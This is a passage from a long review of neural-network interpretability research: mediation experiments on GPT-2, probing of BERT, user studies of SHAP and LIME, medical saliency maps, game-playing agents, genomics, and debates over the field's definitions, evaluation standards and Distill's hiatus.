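After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this passes through a particular neuron, they:

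1. Ran GPT-2 on the "man" sentence and saved the neuron's activation.
2. Ran it on the "nurse" sentence, but replaced the neuron's activation with the saved one.
3. Measured y again. The proportional change is the neuron's indirect effect.

If this swap raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, a small part of the total. The researchers also changed the word while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value, to measure the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron.

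The experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In the small version of GPT-2, swapping the attention weights of just 10 heads had as much effect as swapping all 144. The most influential heads were in the middle layers, and one of them was a head that Vig had already picked out by eye from attention displays. The experiment provided the evidence that this head affected the output.

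Many of the other 134 heads had the opposite effect, so a few heads with strong effects could match the total for the whole set even if the rest mattered.

Similarly, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. But in the small GPT-2, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Measuring effects with a ratio could explain part of this gap, because ratios multiply. If each of ten neurons independently raised y by 60%, their separate effects would add up to 6, but their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. However, Vig and colleagues reported that their findings held up under other measures.

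An intervention is stronger evidence than an observation because it separates the information a network uses from information that is only present. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, but only the first feeds into the next layer. A probe would do equally well on either neuron, but setting the first to zero changes the output and setting the second to zero doesn't. Researchers can also run the same sentence twice and change only one thing, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

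Interventions can still mislead. If two parts of a network do the same job, disabling either one may have no effect. Putting a neuron's value from a "man" sentence into a "nurse" sentence may also create a combination that would never occur naturally. The results for BERT depended on how the researchers scored its answers, and with some scoring methods the effect didn't appear concentrated in a few heads. The method also finds only which parts matter for one chosen behaviour, not what those parts calculate.

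Of the four approaches, intervention has become the most central to later work on networks' internals. TransformerLens made it routine to copy an activation from one run to another. Researchers also use interventions to check newer explanations, including the attribution graphs of 2025.

### What was known about BERT and GPT-3

By 2020 BERT was probably the most closely studied language model. Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that its middle layers contained the most information about grammar. Researchers could recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's vectors, but not from its attention weights, and no single attention head contained the whole structure. GPT-2 looked similar in that its middle layers had the most attention between grammatically related words.

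BERT's predictions also reflected some knowledge of meaning. It rated "to tip a chef" as more likely than "to tip a robin" but less likely than "to tip a waiter". It could supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it couldn't infer that houses are bigger than people.

Other results cast doubt on how much BERT relied on this knowledge. In one study, its predictions stayed the same when researchers shuffled the words or removed the subject and object. In another, replacing the names in a text changed 85% of its answers about who the text was referring to, although probing had shown that its vectors encoded names well. Studies also contradicted one another about where BERT stored simple phrases, and whether BERT ranked above or below a similar model depended on the method used to extract grammar.

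Much of BERT seemed unnecessary. Researchers could reduce most of its layers to a single attention head with little loss in performance, and disabling some heads improved it, by up to 3.2 percentage points in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). Rogers and colleagues concluded that there were still "more questions than answers" about how BERT worked, and that far fewer papers had studied what knowledge BERT used than what knowledge it contained.

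Researchers knew much less about GPT-3. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so outsiders could study its answers but couldn't train probes on its activations or change those activations. nostalgebraist expected the logit lens to help explain GPT-3, but demonstrated it only on GPT-2. The largest model Vig and colleagues tested was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Even with full access to GPT-3, researchers using a display like BertViz would have had 24 times as many attention patterns to examine for each input as with the large version of BERT.

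## Did the tools help the people who used them?

Around 2020, several groups tested whether explanations help people by giving them explanations and measuring what they could then do. Scrambling a network's weights or deleting pixels can show whether an explanation matches the network, but not whether it helps anyone. Some of the studies with people used simpler models than neural networks, so those are mainly evidence about how people read explanations.

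### Data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task and watched 11 data scientists work through it. The task used 1994 US census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used InterpretML's charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and is designed to be readable. The other five used SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees.

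| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
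| Arbitrary bands | Four uneven bands replaced the exact weekly hours | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A question asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. An experienced data scientist could have spotted the two best-known problems, outdated data and too little evidence, almost without looking at the charts.

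The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant saw it and could not explain it, but still concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Others trusted SHAP because it was public and popular. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tools because the explanations were less clear than they had expected.

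Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw scrambled charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did but rated it about as ready for deployment, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. Fewer than 6% could correctly say what the score on a chart's axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

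Everyone in these two studies had a tool, so the results couldn't show whether the tools had made people's judgement worse. A later experiment added a control group. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income:

| Group | People | Minutes taken | Effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
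|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| InterpretML charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. The groups with tools scored only slightly higher. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people think more carefully, but these tools took more effort to use than the plain charts and did not improve accuracy. Their explanation is that people settle for the first answer that seems good enough, and they can get one quickly from a finished chart.

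The experiment does not prove that the tools would do harm in everyday work. Each question included a wrong answer that would look obviously right to someone glancing at the charts, and this trap mainly affected people who had charts. The control group also received some code and a link to software for producing explanations, so the comparison was partly between charts that people received and charts they had to make. The useful lesson could be that people who had to work out how to examine the model seem to have understood it better.

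### Companies

Few explanations reached the people affected by a model's decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The explanations were most often scores for each input, usually Shapley values, and their most common readers were the engineers who had built the model. Of eight deployed uses the paper listed, five served engineers, and the others served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

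One company used Shapley values to explain credit models for banks. Risk analysts looked at the values before a model went live, to check that it used the same inputs a person would. The company had found that LIME's explanations clashed with people's intuition. Customer-support staff could see how much each input had contributed to a decision, but the company had not yet shown these scores to applicants.

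Engineers did find real faults this way. A company that analysed videos of drivers discovered that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But the company could not extend the method from single videos to 100 million frames, because averaging heat maps of different scenes produces nothing meaningful. An insurer tried to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premium.

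Organisations said they kept explanations in-house because the explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement, some were too slow to compute on demand, and some could leak private information about the training data. The disagreements sometimes arose because the model had learned a coincidence in the data. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which followed a workshop organised with the non-profit Partnership on AI, stated that explanation methods were not making models transparent to outsiders. Little seems to have changed for the general public. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a 2026 study of health apps, says LIME, SHAP and similar methods were designed mainly for technical readers, and finds that researchers still haven't systematically evaluated them for anyone else.

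Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that much of their interpretability work consisted of conversations between colleagues. They divided the people involved into builders, who make the model; breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who look for problems in it; and consumers, who use its output. Before any model existed, a builder at a bank might ask business analysts which inputs made sense to them, or write a document with the compliance team to justify each input.

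Practitioners had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. SHAP was more consistent, but the same practitioner did not think it was consistent enough. Simple rankings of inputs were more popular. Another practitioner had learned to skip the top few inputs, which were usually obvious, and look at the fifth or sixth, which might be something new that a business could change.

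The two interview studies show how people used explanations and what they thought of them. They didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and both recruited some participants through the researchers' own contacts or partner organisations.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the answers of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted income from census data. In the first test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers to new ones, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second, they saw an input with the network's answer and predicted whether an edited version would get a different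 answer, first without an explanation and then with one.

Hase and Bansal closed some loopholes that had made earlier results hard to trust. The explanations never covered the cases that students had to predict, and the network was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer each time. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which finds words or values that nearly guarantee the prediction; a prototype method, which shows a similar training example; a method that edits the input step by step until the prediction flips; and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points. It groups the same 2,166 responses first by data and then by test:

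| Method | Film reviews | Income data | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Step-by-step edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data from about 71% to 82%, a worthwhile gain if real. But the margin of error was about 9 points, and twenty such comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance alone. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed real benefits elsewhere.

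One review began "Pretty much sucks" but later praised a funny moment or two. LIME gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", so when the edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", students could work out that the prediction would stay positive. Students got five of six answers right after seeing explanations from LIME or the prototype method, compared with three of six before. In another review, the edits changed the prediction to negative, but LIME had given every word a tiny weight, so students saw no sign of the change in the explanation.

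Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions by the students. Companies that judge explanations by whether users like them may therefore learn little about whether the explanations work.

An accurate explanation can still fail to help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the whole formula, and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same predictions in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

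People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at knowing when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people guessed better with the model than without it, though on average they would have done better still by copying its prediction exactly.

The last apartment was chosen to test whether people would catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, greatly overestimated its price. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the mistake, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. A later experiment supported this, as the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who had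 written down their own estimates before seeing the model also did better.

This result bears on the dispute about faithfulness because the explanation was the model's own formula, and no explanation could have been more faithful. Better attribution methods would not by themselves fix a problem with users' attention, but a warning about unusual inputs might.

### Medical images

Doctors and researchers often used saliency maps to show where a disease was. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays in which experts had marked the affected area. They scored each map from 0 to 1 with a measure that rewards marking all of the diseased area and nothing else. For comparison, they trained networks directly to find the area, and also averaged the experts' markings over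 many patients to make a single map, which they used for everyone:

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Every method failed at least one of the researchers' tests. XRAI, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels, was the only one that clearly beat the average map, which ignores the patient's X-ray. It also gave the most consistent maps when the researchers retrained the classifier. But its maps changed too little when they scrambled the classifier's weights, so some of that consistency may have come from the X-rays.

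The maps could have been faithful to the network and still scored low. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map should mark the tube, and will score badly. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that saliency maps were never meant for finding the edges of a disease, but tested them because clinical researchers used them that way. They advised training a network to find the area instead, which is hard to dispute for that purpose. They also cited one study in which clinicians' readings were no better with saliency maps and the model's prediction than with the prediction alone, and another in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation.

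The same kind of map was much more useful to people looking for mistakes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from a public collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, while more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients came from a single US hospital. The networks could use any difference between the two sources as a shortcut to the right answer.

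The investigation went in stages:

1. DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, and about half of their predictive performance disappeared.
2. Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the image borders, the shoulders, or the small letters that show which side of the body is which.
3. A second kind of network altered X-rays from one group to look like the other. It changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed the letters.
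4. The researchers swapped the letters between X-rays from the two groups. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.
5. They moved the collarbones to the top edge of an X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

Testing in new hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. The maps helped narrow down the problem, and the edits confirmed that the letters and the position of the body affected the predictions. The hospital tests alone could not have shown this. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked on the outside data, so part of the performance that remained there still came from shortcuts.

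Later studies repeated parts of this approach. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps for correct diagnoses marked relevant parts of the lungs but also wires, tubes and written annotations, which the researchers described only as possible shortcuts. *RoentMod*, a 2026 tool, makes the editing step more realistic. It adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray that shows none, and researchers then check whether a classifier's predictions for other diseases change. Human readers checked the altered X-rays, and the researchers discarded those that looked unrealistic or showed an unintended disease.

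Finding a fault in a classifier is different from helping a doctor with one patient. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that existing methods were unlikely to give doctors justified trust in individual decisions or to protect patients from bias, and recommended thorough testing of a model's performance instead. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws. The COVID-19 study fits this view because it used the maps to investigate a model, not to treat patients.

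*To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may care more about whether a system has proved accurate than about how it reached an answer, and that they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts that many of the criticisms are valid but argues that people still need explanations to keep control of medical AI, because clinical testing alone cannot ensure that control. This is a good argument for having explanations that work, but a weaker one for relying on the existing ones, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds unstable and insufficiently tested in clinics.

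### Game-playing agents

Games let researchers test an explanation by changing what a network sees. In reinforcement learning, a network, or agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn rewards. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that played Atari games. They complained that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned some of these explanations into predictions, which they tested by altering one object at a time in a modified version of the games.

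In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Saliency maps often lit up around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned this strategy. If it had, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved it sideways, but it did not do so reliably. In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the score display. Different changes to the displayed score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the maps looked much the same each time. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps were useful for suggesting ideas but not for confirming them.

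In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues got further by combining attribution with analysis of hidden neurons. Their agent played CoinRun, a game with a new layout each time, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. They grouped the activations of one hidden layer into a few features, looked at what activated each one, and gave them labels such as "enemy" or "saw". They then used attribution to show how much each feature affected the agent's choices and its estimate of success.

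This let them replay the agent's rare failures moment by moment. The agent had no memory, so it could jump away from one danger and land on another that had moved out of view. Some failures also involved bad luck, because the agent chose its moves partly at random.

To check the labels, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to a particular feature. When they removed the saw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from under 1% to about 13%, while its other failures hardly changed. A wrong label would probably have produced a different pattern of failures. The features were also easier to interpret in agents trained on a greater variety of levels, which may help explain why Olah found so few meaningful features in some agents trained on Atari games.

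### Genomics

Attribution may have been most productive in biology, where researchers used networks to learn about cells. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict, from a stretch of DNA, exactly where four proteins attach to it. These proteins, which include Sox2 and Nanog, help keep mouse stem cells in their flexible state.

The BPNet researchers used DeepLIFT to score how much each DNA letter contributed to the network's predictions, and another program to group similar high-scoring stretches. The recurring patterns were the short sequences that each protein seemed to recognise. They could then place these sequences in artificial DNA, vary the distance between them, and see how BPNet's predictions changed.

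The team found that Nanog tended to attach at sites spaced about 10.5 letters apart. That is roughly one full turn of the DNA helix, so the sites lie on the same side of it. BPNet also predicted that the influence between proteins could be one-sided, with a Sox2 site helping Nanog to attach nearby but a Nanog site doing little for Sox2. When the team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change single letters in living cells and measured where the proteins attached, the results supported this prediction.

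Attribution scores can be useful in this setting even if they are unreliable. If only three of ten suggested patterns are real, a laboratory can test all ten and still learn three new facts. A doctor who sees one heat map for one patient has no such test, and must either trust the map or ignore it. The COVID-19 researchers could swap the letters on an X-ray, and the CoinRun researchers could blind an agent to saws, so a misleading map would have wasted some of their time but would not have become their conclusion.

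The data scientists in the 2020 study could have counted how many people in the census data were 38 and seen at once that something was wrong. Most did not check, because the chart already seemed to answer the question.

Laboratory tests are also limited as evidence about networks. The CRISPR experiment showed that BPNet had learned something true about cells, but not how it had calculated its predictions.

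## Why did researchers call the field immature?

By 2020 researchers had published a great deal on interpretability, but they still disagreed about what the word meant, how to test an explanation, and what there was inside a network to explain. Dao and Lee counted about 18,500 search results on interpretability for neural networks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had reported more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning generally for the five years to 2017. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) called the literature "downright confusing", partly because papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

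### No agreed definition

Papers made claims about interpretability without defining it. Lipton thought that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only sounded scientific. From his reading of the literature, he leaned toward the second explanation.

The common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks shows why this matters. Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent:

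- **Simulatability:** a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a single best solution.

A linear model with ten familiar inputs passes all three tests. It fails the first if it has 10,000 inputs, and the second if engineers have heavily processed the inputs. The claim is therefore safe only for algorithmic transparency. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination might get a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without these, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

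Researchers also used the same words in conflicting ways. For Gilpin and colleagues, interpretability was a first step towards explainability, which also required that people could question and audit a system. Rudin, writing in the same year, preferred models she called "interpretable" and used "explainable" for a black box with a second model attached to approximate it. "Explainable AI" could therefore mean a higher standard than interpretability or a lower one, depending on the writer.

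Olah and colleagues quoted Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of a well-known method for generating images: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Researchers can study interpretability without an agreed definition, just as biologists study life without one. Lipton asked only that each paper state which sense of the word it meant and give evidence for that sense, which any researcher could have done without a consensus.

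### Three rival tests

A bigger obstacle was that researchers had no agreed test. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought most evaluation rested on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". Olah and colleagues described three standards that researchers had borrowed, or could borrow, from other fields.

Many deep learning researchers wanted a benchmark, a standard test that scores every method. Benchmarks had worked well for image classification because people had labelled the photographs. Nobody has labels for how a network works, so an interpretability benchmark has to measure a stand-in. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought stand-ins were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. A stand-in can be misleading, as with ROAR, a benchmark that deletes pixels and retrains the network, which gave some methods better scores partly because their top pixels were close together.

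Researchers in human–computer interaction preferred user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps someone. Dao and Lee called people the most reliable measure. In the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human ratings could not establish whether an explanation was faithful. Gilpin and colleagues passed on a related warning that people favour simple descriptions, so designers who rely on human ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

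User studies are also expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the best test was to have experts use a method in their real work, with simplified tasks for ordinary people as a cheaper substitute. They proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell recorded how much the method helped with the task. Researchers could then use patterns in the table to predict which method would suit a new task. But each cell would require a separate experiment in a real application.

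Olah and colleagues favoured the standard of natural science, which is to make falsifiable claims, such as predictions about what editing a circuit's weights will do. This tests whether an explanation is true more directly than the other two standards do. However, a claim can pass the test and still be useless, and a correct claim about one circuit doesn't show whether the rest of the network is equally understandable.

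The same tool could do well on one test and badly on another. Guided backpropagation failed a test in which researchers scrambled a network's weights, did well when they blurred the patches it ranked highest, and received high ratings from eye specialists. Researchers had not agreed on how to decide which result mattered most.

### Did networks contain meaningful features at all?

Researchers also disagreed about what they were studying. Some thought it almost obvious that neurons detect meaningful things such as ears or wheels. Others suspected that networks relied mainly on texture, small local patterns, or patterns that people can't see, and that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed to detect ears.

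Olah and colleagues found the disagreement hard to pin down because people lacked words for the difference between a dog detector and a texture detector that usually activates on dogs. In ordinary photographs, the two would respond to almost the same pictures. To tell them apart, a researcher would need unusual pictures, such as a fur coat or a hairless dog. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that most were understandable, or that combinations of them were.

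In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) were wary of conclusions drawn from pictures of single neurons. They thought these pictures encouraged three unproven assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron does a separate part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. People's intuitions come from a world of two or three dimensions, but a network's inputs have far more.

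They retold an example about a neuron that detects random noise. Suppose the neuron's activation rises with the probability that an image came from noise centred on grey. The most probable single image is then plain grey, because grey is the most probable value for every pixel. But real noise images are nowhere near plain grey, because many small deviations add up:

typical distance from grey = σ × √n

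Here σ is the typical deviation of one number and n is how many numbers the image contains. An InceptionV1 input image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the typical distance is about 388σ. Nearly every noise image lies within a few σ of it. Feature visualisation would produce a grey square, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron detects blank walls.

### A field without a paradigm

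Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a science without a paradigm, an idea from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm is a body of successful work from which researchers learn which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. It lets them do "normal science", which means solving puzzles within a shared framework. Before a field has its first paradigm, researchers split into schools that each start from their own foundations. Kuhn's examples included early research on electricity, in which some investigators treated attraction as fundamental, some treated repulsion as equally basic, and others thought of electricity as a fluid.

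Olah and colleagues found this description "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, which had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. They credited the comparison to conversations with Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher.

The comparison describes the disagreements well, but parts of the field already looked like normal science. Attribution researchers shared formulas, datasets and axioms, and they regularly found flaws in one another's methods and proposed replacements. Leavitt and Morcos noted that some replacements also had serious flaws, and took this as evidence that repeated testing was essential.

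The lack of consensus may also have arisen partly because researchers used the name "interpretability" for several different fields. Explaining predictions to users and recovering a network's algorithm are different goals, and there is little reason to expect them to share a standard. Calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" also implied that a paradigm was coming, which nobody could know.

Leavitt and Morcos offered a more practical diagnosis: too few measurements, falsifiable hypotheses and controlled experiments with people, methods that nobody had properly checked, and attractive pictures that gave a false sense of understanding. Fixing these problems does not require a new paradigm. For example, the test that scrambled a network's weights was an ordinary control experiment, and it exposed faults in popular methods while researchers were still arguing over definitions.

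Olah and colleagues were more hopeful about work that consisted mostly of observation. They sensed some worry among interpretability researchers that their work was too qualitative for others to take seriously. They pointed out that microscopes had languished as scientific instruments for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed biology.

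This history shows that careful looking can start a science, but not that it usually does. Around 1900, astronomers drew detailed maps of Martian canals that do not exist. Even with microscopes, it took 174 years to get from *Micrographia* in 1665 to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839. Microscopists could also check their instrument on something familiar, such as a hair. Researchers who used feature visualisation in 2020 had few networks they already understood well enough to check it against.

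### Academic credit and Distill

Career incentives made this kind of work harder to pursue. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by another researcher after long exchanges with Olah, explains that academic credit in machine learning came mainly from conference papers, which reviewers judged on whether they set a new benchmark record. Someone who spent months studying ten curve detectors would have no record to report. According to the essay, Olah thought few people noticed the problem for the same reason that someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, that person would notice if the analysis were missing.

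Olah helped found Distill, an online journal, partly to change these incentives. In the launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), Nielsen described articles that would combine explanation, code, data and interactive pictures, so readers could work directly with a model. A Distill author recalled in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) that Olah valued such work because "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss", meaning its error on new examples. The editors hoped a proper journal would let researchers get academic credit for explanations and visualisations. Distill published much of the work on feature visualisation, activation atlases and circuits.

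The journal Distill (2018) reported that it had more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, but had published only 12 papers. Its volunteer editors sometimes spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article.

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a hiatus of a year, which its website now calls indefinite. The editors gave several reasons:

- They no longer believed that the journal changed how institutions treated unusual work. Open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones remained unmoved.
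- The main obstacle for authors was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills that such articles required, not the lack of a journal.
- Editors had to coach authors closely and then decide whether to reject them.
- The community was so small that editors wrote many of the articles, which some critics saw as corrupt.
- Several volunteers had burned out, and reviews had become slow.

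Only the first reason is about academic incentives. Most of the others come from running a demanding journal with a few volunteers, so Distill's closure is weak evidence that nobody wanted this kind of research.

The editors expected most such work to appear on authors' own websites, and doubted that ordinary peer review caught many errors. Anthropic's interpretability team has since published much of its research on its own site. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Publishing this way is quick and honest about uncertainty, but readers have to do most of the checking themselves, in a field where a convincing picture can easily be wrong.

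The Circuits group also discussed its work in an open channel on Distill's Slack, a group-chat service, where outsiders could comment and join in. It took advice from neuroscientists, including Brian Wandell, who stressed the importance of studying whole families of neurons. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already had standards of evidence for studying circuits. This was sensible because the young field could then borrow some standards instead of inventing them all.

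### Should people use readable models instead?

Rudin, who wanted readable models for high-stakes decisions, thought much of the field was working on the wrong problem. One way to train such a model is to minimise a total that includes its size:

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least 1 percentage point. If a three-rule model gets 33% of the examples wrong and a ten-rule model gets 30% wrong, their totals (error plus 0.01 per rule) are 0.36 and 0.40, so training selects the three-rule model. Checking every possible list of rules would take far too long, so a program called CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts. In under a minute, it found the three-rule model of rearrest that Rudin compared with COMPAS.

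Many researchers assumed that readable models were less accurate. An announcement from DARPA, the US military research agency, included a graph of this trade-off, but Rudin pointed out that the graph had no numbers on its axes and no data behind it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more accuracy by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

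Complicated models also create more chances for human error. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If people mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Explanations may not reveal what went wrong. In an example from Rudin, the saliency maps for one photograph of a dog looked almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

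Rudin suggested that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Without such rules, companies have little reason to switch, because nobody will pay much for a model made of three short rules. Better tools for neural networks would not help with COMPAS, which is a trade secret and would probably be readable if its owner published it.

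These arguments, like the COMPAS comparison, have less force outside tabular data. Lipton warned in 2016 that insisting on transparency could rule out models that outperform people, and that gaining doctors' trust today might mean giving up better health care later. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), argues that opacity in medical systems is a problem because it can make it harder to ensure that a system works on new patients, and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with its help. On this view, a readable model is preferable only if it helps with those things.

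The lack of a shared definition of interpretability would also complicate a ban. Rudin holds that the term means different things in different fields, so regulators would have to decide separately what counts as readable for bail, loans and X-rays. The reporting rule seems the better place to start, because a poor definition would then lead to an unhelpful comparison rather than a ban on a useful system.

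### Is interpretability the real need?

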